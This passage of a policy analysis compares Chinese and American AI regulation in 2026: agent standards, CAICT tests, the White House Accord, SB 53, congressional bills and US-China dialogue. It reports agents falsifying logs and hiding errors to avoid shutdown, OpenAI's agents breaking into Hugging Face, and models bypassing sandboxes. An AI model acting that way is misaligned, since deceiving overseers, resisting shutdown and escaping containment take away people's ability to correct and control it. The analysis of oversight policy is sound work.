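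The same judgements could support a different ranking. Suppose a data leak has a 50% chance of happening in a given year and causes 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 0.1% chance and causes 10,000 units. The expected harm is 0.5 units for the leak and 10 for loss of control, so a regulator who multiplied likelihood by severity would put loss of control first. CAICT must have given near-term likelihood and maturity more weight than this calculation does. That weighting is sensible for deciding what to regulate this year, since it is hard to write a good test for a technology that doesn't exist yet, but it would be a poor guide if AI suddenly became much more capable, as in the "leap" that TC260 had described two months earlier.

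CAICT recommended long-term monitoring of the danger and technical preparation for it, and named "alignment resistance" as one of two types of frontier risk. Another of its reports lists "value alignment lapses" among unknown risks, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Four people wrote that report, including some from the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so at least some officials know the terms alignment researchers use.

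CAICT's own tests mostly follow its priorities. In April 2024 its safety benchmark covered "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to what alignment researchers worry about. But ChinAI found that a May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, in which a model makes things up. In July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts. These tests were demanding, but they mainly covered misuse and faulty code. CAICT observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks.

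Participation in CAICT's tests also seems to be voluntary. According to ChinAI, CAICT invited companies to register their models for the 2026 round and promised to issue certificates and publish the results, although it had kept most earlier results anonymous. Four days before Xi's speech, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building another benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

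CAICT made its ranking eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it may now consider some loss of control more likely. The officials who regulate agents had started to take loss of control more seriously before the break-in.

### Rules for agents

AI Safety in China points out that China was already drafting security standards for agents when the OpenClaw craze began. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action. Most were practical problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But Concordia AI sees some concern about human control in the proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in its actions. TC260 also proposed eight new standards and prioritised six for the next one to two years.

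In May the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued joint guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published in The Standard (2026).

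If a factory's AI purchasing agent starts ordering the same part every minute, under the guidelines its developer should be able to notice the problem, stop the orders and undo the damage. The factory's staff should have the final say over what the agent buys. This is the closest Chinese policy comes to requiring that humans can direct, correct and stop an AI system. But the word "operational" seems to refer to a fault in one company's system, which is much less serious than AI that nobody can bring back under control.

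It isn't clear how strictly officials will apply the guidelines, and The Standard describes no penalties for ignoring them. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would be a stronger commitment. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world.

How much the standard helps with alignment will depend on what developers have to test. Researchers from a Beijing university and the telecoms company China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious, and eight behaved badly more than 65% of the time. Concordia AI adds that when agents thought someone might shut them down, they falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. A developer who relies on the logs to decide when to intervene would then do so too late, so a stop button is not enough without tests of whether agents conceal what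 they are doing.

Officials have begun to describe this kind of danger. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the CAC called for vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed test environments), evade safety limits and attack real systems. OpenAI's models had done this in July. Wang also had a Chinese example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, according to The Straits Times.

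Less than two weeks later, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that American AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. Both officials were talking about *anquan*, but Wang was worried about what models might do on their own, and Chen about what a rival country's models might do to China.

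Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. The Straits Times reports that under China's standards, developers may commission outside safety assessments and researchers are expected to test and audit open models. China's preference for open models makes monitors somewhat less necessary, but outside experts still can't see what happens during training or examine models that a company uses only internally.

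### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association has more prestige than visible power. *AI Safety in China #19* (Concordia AI, 2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched it at the AI summit in France in February 2025. That July, an NDRC official said the institutions had set it up "with the support of the government", the first public confirmation of state backing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a "pivotal moment" for governing frontier AI in China, but says it must overcome substantial domestic challenges.

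A budget for the association is hard to find. Concordia AI describes the association's first major public event as three hours of speeches and panels and the release of updated safety commitments for companies. Nothing in that account suggests that the association can inspect models or delay their release.

The commitments are voluntary. Five more companies had joined the original 17 by July 2025, and all promised to have safety teams and test their models. In the new version they also promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields", without saying which. They dropped an earlier reference to research on agents and robots. CAICT had collected 43 examples of companies carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the examples too generic to show what any one company did.

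At the same conference, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more specific framework, with red lines for dangers including strategic deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human supervision. The laboratory then tested 18 large models against these limits. The framework is so far only a guideline for developers, but it shows that Chinese researchers could supply much of the content for a binding rule on loss of control.

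The association may also lose some of its role abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that China's new international organisation for AI cooperation will replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, official media listed three goals for it, and only coordinated governance had much to do with safety. The other two were innovation and giving more countries access to AI.

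### Rules since July 2026

After Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted in the DigiChina forum that China would soon require more testing of models' capabilities before release and limit what companies could release. By early December, officials had announced plans in this direction. TC260 had also published version 3.0 of its framework, which Concordia AI covered on 23 September. Earlier versions were not binding.

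On 3 November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng set out the most ambitious plan, saying that the government was speeding up legislation on the development and use of AI. According to the South Korean news report *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* (SBS), Wang said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* (Báo Mới), a Vietnamese report on the same briefing, adds that safety standards would cover a model's whole life, with transition periods to make compliance easier.

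A duty to disclose incidents would help with alignment. If a Chinese laboratory's agent escaped from a test, its competitors could learn what went wrong and avoid the same mistake. But officials had not yet written the rules Wang described, and he also promised companies more room for trial and error.

A general AI law looks further away. A Chinese diplomat told a United Nations meeting in August that research into broader legislation was accelerating, but *China Newsletter* (2026), from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, confirms that China still had no dedicated national AI law. In April, two articles in state media had argued against passing one yet.

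The legal scholars' proposal most relevant to alignment comes from Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Citing warnings about misaligned superintelligence, he proposes letting the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. Concordia AI notes that he would set strict conditions to prevent abuse. Adopting his proposal would be much stronger evidence of the leadership's concern than a speech, because using the power would mean holding back a Chinese company while it competes with American ones.

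In October China introduced export controls on AI. Arcesati had warned in July that such controls could reflect either fear of misaligned models or a wish to keep know-how in the country. Concordia AI doesn't expect the controls to end the release of open-weight models, which suggests the government doesn't yet consider those models too dangerous to share.

Most of the finished measures since the summer deal with other problems. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court told judges how to apply existing law to disputes over AI. Greenberg Traurig says that judges deciding whether a company was at fault should consider how autonomous its system was and what precautions it took. This gives companies a reason to invest in safeguards, but a court can act only after something has gone wrong. In November the State Council issued an 18-point plan to protect workers, which asks companies to warn employees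 before replacing them with AI, as described by Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*

Regulators have been especially precise about emotional attachment to machines. Rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July, ban virtual partners for minors. The CAC weakened another requirement because of practical difficulties. Concordia AI notes that an earlier draft required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal, while the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures". In December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard that would stop humanoid robots from encouraging emotional dependence and let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional* (2026).

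These priorities may reflect what regulators can check, so they don't prove that officials worry more about lonely teenagers than about losing control of AI. An inspector can easily check whether an app offers virtual girlfriends to minors, but nobody has a reliable test of whether a highly capable model will remain under human control.

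## What American politicians say, and what American law requires

American federal law does not require companies to test whether people can control an AI model before releasing it. President Trump cancelled an order that made developers report their safety tests to the government, and has since relied on voluntary promises from the companies. California has gone further, with a binding law that explicitly mentions loss of control. Congress has refused to override such state laws but hasn't passed a federal law on frontier AI. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections makes a federal law more likely, although AI was an election issue mostly because of data centres and jobs.

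### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed loss of control in its definition of "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One of the definition's three examples was a model that permitted "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Developers of dual-use foundation models had to report the results of safety tests to the government. The order did not require them to test for deception in particular, and officials could not block a release because of the results. The order was binding, but the next president could cancel it by signing another.

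Biden's administration also created the AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST. Some of its early guidance was about misuse. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes guidelines to help developers stop people from using increasingly capable systems to harm individuals, public safety or national security.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. His AI Action Plan followed in July. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026), the plan had three pillars (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security) and aimed to remove "red tape and onerous regulation".

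The Action Plan did discuss the technical problem behind alignment. It called the inner workings of frontier systems "poorly understood" and recommended that the government fund research on interpretability and control. But it treated unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and it gave developers no new duties.

In the same month, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." Like China's rules on chatbots, it set political requirements for a model's answers, but only for models that federal agencies buy. American companies can sell everyone else models that don't meet these requirements.

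The administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI still cooperates voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

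It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. The new name presumably follows from Trump's decision in September 2026 that the government should say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The name is weak evidence of what the centre does, and WilmerHale expects Congress to ask more useful questions, such as which models it now evaluates and whether changes in leadership and staff have weakened it.

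### The order of June 2026

Trump's most important order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about hacking. It directs security agencies to develop a secret benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners.

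Developers can also decline, and this part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The order's criteria don't include whether a model deceives its developers or resists being switched off, so a model that hid its mistakes well would fall outside the scheme if it was bad at hacking.

Hacking tests provide some evidence about loss of control, because an agent may need hacking skills to escape from a closed environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But these tests measure a model's abilities, and alignment researchers also want to know what it would do without being asked.

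The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. That wording applies to a criminal who sends an agent to steal data, but it applies less clearly to the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not told its agents to attack another company.

### Self-policing

Trump still opposed restrictions after that break-in and several other incidents. In mid-September, according to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. The same day, he met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI at the White House and signed a one-page agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

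The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator will check them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

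The wording of the first promise is close to alignment researchers' concerns. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models". The text also says that a company's technology should behave "as intended". Trump therefore signed a document that treats misalignment as a real problem, in the same month that he dismissed guardrails.

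The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would keep their promise. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

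Basu also mentions a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team would be little help if executives could ignore its warnings too. The board committee might be more useful, because it would hear from both that team and the outside auditors.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force held a follow-up meeting with the companies and announced deadlines, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing these deadlines, but they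 make the Accord easier to check than the voluntary commitments of Chinese AI companies, for which CAICT published only generic examples.

On 4 October Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a matter of national security, much as he did in the June order, but it gives little indication of whether Clayton will give priority to foreign hackers or to models that nobody can control.

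The new vocabulary makes American documents harder to interpret. Trump explains in Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* that he prefers "super" because "the other word is a fake word". Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans, which many of them fear. An American official who mentions super intelligence may now mean a chatbot that answers tax questions, so counting uses of the term would greatly exaggerate official concern.

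### What the states require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

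Several clauses concern loss of control. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one possible cause. A company's plan must also address models that get around human oversight while the company is using them internally. A company may use its most capable model for months before selling it, so a rule that applied only at release would come too late.

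Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Such incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

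These definitions are so narrow that an agent can break into another company's computers without meeting them. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so the clause on loss of control would not apply. The clause on deception might apply, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a catastrophe was more likely.

WilmerHale says that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have "replicated" SB 53, with duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

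Most other state laws that companies complain about have little to do with alignment. California's AB 2013 makes developers summarise their training data, and SB 942 requires watermarks on AI-generated content. A Colorado law, since repealed and replaced, would have required companies to check whether their systems discriminated in hiring or lending. So the number of state AI laws is a poor measure of how much state legislators worry about losing control of AI.

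### Attempts to override them

Congress has twice declined to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Supporters of the ban then failed to attach similar language to the annual defence bill.

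The 99–1 vote is the clearest count of opinion in Congress. It shows that almost no senator was willing to leave AI without state regulation for ten years when Congress had nothing to put in its place. It isn't evidence that 99 senators fear misaligned AI, because a senator could have voted to protect children from chatbots, to preserve a state's law on deepfakes, or out of a belief that states should generally make their own laws.

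Trump then tried without Congress, ordering the Commerce Department in December 2025 to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered too onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed the order. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts.

The most serious attempt at a compromise is a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them keep regulating how people use AI. In return, large developers would have duties like those in California, undergo an independent audit every six months, and face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.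 The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model taking harmful action "without meaningful human oversight".

The auditors would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems, which is more than any Chinese or American law now guarantees. But they would check whether the company followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could easily pass. One safety group thought the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unions and consumer groups objected mainly to the bill overriding state laws.

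Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. By September, eleven bills on subjects such as research and technology programmes had passed the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. The part about frontier safety became the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, so only six of the 435 House members sponsored the Act when it was introduced. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the new members arrive in January 2027.

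### Who in Congress wants restrictions

People who otherwise agree on little have called for restricting AI, from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Sanders wants a national ban on new data centres, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). A ban would slow the training of larger models, but people also want one because of electricity bills, so support for it doesn't necessarily show concern about alignment. Sanders has shown more direct interest in alignment by appearing on a panel with Zeng Yi, who warned there that nobody knew how to keep superintelligence safe.

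Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the break-in at Hugging Face. Unlike a speech, an investigation can force a company to explain what its engineers knew, but it doesn't change what the law requires the company to do before its next test.

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that his priority was catastrophic risk, including AI systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend, which is nearly a definition of misalignment. He added that safety advocates and large AI companies already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. But he said he hadn't seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor yet". American politicians can discuss misalignment more explicitly than most Chinese officials do and still pass no federal law about it.

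### What the midterm elections changed

In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. From January Democrats will control committees and can call hearings and demand documents from the administration and AI companies.

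Some of the new members know the subject well, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a seat in the House. Maria Cantwell, who opposes overriding state AI laws, is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. WilmerHale therefore considers a broad federal override unlikely, but expects bills on frontier safety, incident reporting and "kill switch" requirements.

Shakeel Hashim, who writes about AI policy for the newsletter Transformer, is more optimistic about regulation. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that within the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, one that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. If the Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Hashim also thinks Trump might sign it because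 he hates losing and because the companies are softening their opposition.

Hashim's prediction depends heavily on Trump changing his mind. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that the president can veto any bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. Even with the 56 senators and 261 representatives that Hashim considered possible on the morning after the election, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them if everyone voted. That many Republicans might defy Trump after another serious incident, but this seems unlikely in an ordinary year.

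The election is also weak evidence about what voters think of alignment. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (International Business Times, *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*). The poll combined AI and data centres in one question, and campaigns had spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres, nearly all of them negative. Voters also passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute. Candidates who talked about AI mostly discussed jobs, electricity bills and children's safety.

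Money from the AI industry did not decide the result either. Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates, lost the only competitive general-election race it entered. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a rival group that wants more regulation. Such a donation is evidence of a company's concern, but imperfect evidence, because the company may also want regulation that would burden its competitors. This kind of evidence exists only in America, since no Chinese company could openly finance a campaign to replace legislators who oppose regulating it.

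### "China will not slow down"

The most common argument against American restrictions is that China would use them to catch up, and it has already affected policy. In late May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an earlier version of Trump's June order, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight, and that Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China.

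The draft was nearly identical to the order he signed on 2 June, and it too ruled out mandatory licensing. A voluntary scheme seems unlikely to have ended America's lead, but opponents may have feared that it would become compulsory, since some officials had compared it to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

Erin Houchin, a Republican who supports Obernolte and Trahan's draft, uses the argument differently, to object to the burden of following many state laws at once. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, she says that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws." One strict federal law would remove that burden, so her argument supports national regulation at least as well as it supports having none.

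The general version of the argument is that regulation would slow American companies substantially, that Chinese companies would not also slow down, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents regulation might prevent. Someone who rejects any one of these claims has a reason to support at least some restrictions.

Whether the first claim is true depends on the rule. Government approval for every new model could take months, and a company that waited for it might lose customers to a Chinese competitor. But a company can report an incident or let auditors read its records while it trains its next model. The argument is therefore stronger against licences and pauses than against the duties in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

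Chinese policy partly supports the second claim. Xi Jinping did not suggest slowing down even when he spoke about loss of control in July. But China does constrain its companies, which already have to satisfy a regulator before they launch a chatbot. Amodei proposes that countries coordinate the pace of development so that restraint is mutual. Each government would then have to check what the other's companies were doing, and neither has offered that access.

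The third claim is the hardest to settle. Its defenders can reasonably say that the Chinese government would use a large lead in AI to threaten other countries or to tighten its control at home. The usual reply is that a misaligned system would be dangerous whoever built it. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, and America's lead over China did not protect it. Which danger seems greater depends on how likely one thinks loss of control is, so people who disagree about alignment will also disagree about the race.

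Some critics don't discuss China. MeriTalk quotes Liz Shuler, who heads America's largest federation of unions, as objecting to restricting states that are trying to keep workers safe. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argues that states have protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled. These are good reasons for keeping state laws until Congress passes something better, but they wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the main danger is losing to China.

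The administration has also not always acted in line with its argument. The Commerce Department has approved sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Democrats in Congress are investigating how it made those decisions. If a small delay to American companies would be dangerous, giving Chinese companies more computing power should be dangerous too, even if, as officials may think, the sales keep those companies dependent on American suppliers.

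### Three rules compared

The table compares what the two countries require on testing, incidents and audits. The last column combines the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, which Congress had not passed.

| | China | American federal rules | California (SB 53) | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Chatbots must pass a test of at least 2,000 questions, mostly on content | Government access to some models for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Large developers assess catastrophic risks under their own published plan | Developers disclose which risks they assessed and the results |
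| Reporting incidents | Officials announced a broader duty to disclose in November 2026, but had not written the rules | No duty specific to frontier AI | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | The same deadlines as California |
| Outside audit | Optional | Promised in the Accord, with no legal force | Companies must explain how they use outside assessors, but needn't hire any | Every six months |

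China is stricter before release because a government agency sets the test and can keep a product off the market. California's law comes closer to addressing alignment because it covers models that deceive their developers or escape their control. If a company trained a chatbot that criticised the Communist Party and hid its mistakes from its engineers, the Chinese regulator would probably reject it for the criticism and might never discover the deception. In California, the company could legally release the chatbot but might have to report the deception if it made a catastrophe more likely.

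The penalties also differ. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company like OpenAI, which in September was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion. A Chinese company can't legally launch a product that fails the content test. It therefore has a much stronger reason to make its model avoid forbidden subjects than an American company has to report a model that deceives it.

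## What the two governments have agreed about AI risk, and how each reports it

China and the United States have agreed to discuss AI risks, tell each other about AI incidents and leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans. They have not announced any limit on what companies may build. An American official has described a broader November 2026 agreement on military decisions, but China doesn't appear to have confirmed it. Most of the evidence comes from readouts, the accounts that governments publish of their own meetings. Officials choose what goes into a readout, so comparing the two governments' readouts of the same meeting can show what each wants people to notice.

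### From Bletchley to Beijing

China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. It warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and mentioned problems of control and of alignment with human intent. Later public agreements between China and the United States have been less explicit about misalignment. But the declaration created no duties, and with so many signatories it is hard to tell how much either government cared about the passage on control and alignment.

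American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said publicly that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts. The agreement concerns how much people delegate to machines, not whether machines do what people intend, so it would rule out letting even a perfectly aligned system launch a nuclear missile without a human decision. It would also limit the damage that a misaligned system could do. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, because neither was known to want software to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

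Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covered beef, poultry, soybeans and 200 Boeing aircraft, but not AI. Chinese sources gave AI more attention. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote that the meeting had helped bring AI "into a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". In July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua. The leaders had therefore presumably reached some understanding on AI in Beijing. The fact sheet was mainly a list of benefits for American workers and farmers, so its omission of AI is only weak evidence that American officials weren't worried about it.

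It isn't clear when the AI dialogue began. China's commerce ministry says it began during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. According to the ministry's account in Global Times, the two sides put Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in charge and held the first session at once. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* cites the American administration as saying the first talks would be in November.

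He Lifeng and Scott Bessent are the two countries' chief trade negotiators. They are senior enough to reach their leaders quickly, but neither is an AI specialist. Discussing AI alongside trade also makes it easier for either side to exchange cooperation on safety for concessions on tariffs or chips.

### One agreement with two names

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published its account of the results on the Friday evening, and the Chinese government followed on the Saturday. The table compares the passages on AI, using wording quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

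| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning system | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
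| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The first four rows are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together, with each government then using its own name for the technology. The accounts differ on the last row. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. Mint reports that China neither confirmed nor denied this. China's foreign ministry politely avoided adopting the term, saying that it attached importance to the American position and that all parties could seek consensus as the technology developed.

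"Super intelligence" is just the Trump administration's term for AI, so the agreement's American name makes it sound more alarming than it is. The text gives benefits as much space as risks and doesn't mention loss of control.

Bessent, the American official in charge of the dialogue, was more specific about the risks. Yeni Şafak reports that he wanted future talks to cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remarks on human control were much like Xi's.

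Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Xi as saying in Washington that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep the development of AI under human control.

Afterwards, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, quotes him as saying both that the leaders had talked about the subject at length and that they hadn't spent much time on it. China can hardly have wanted both to leave AI alone and to halt American development, so Trump's descriptions of China's position are unreliable.

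### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's official readout reports Xi's remarks on AI in one sentence, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's English version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), translates *anquan* as "security", although "safety" would fit the rest of the sentence at least as well.

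The readout also says Trump wanted more cooperation on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". Chinese officials used that term, which Trump prefers, when reporting his remarks and the ordinary Chinese word for AI when reporting Xi's. They left out the incident channel, the planned dialogue and any reservations Trump had about regulation. Someone who read only this text would think the two leaders broadly agreed.

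Euronews gave European readers a different impression with its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The article reported Trump as warning that regulation could hamper innovation. But on the same day, he told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi both thought some limits would be good, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張's Hong Kong report, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

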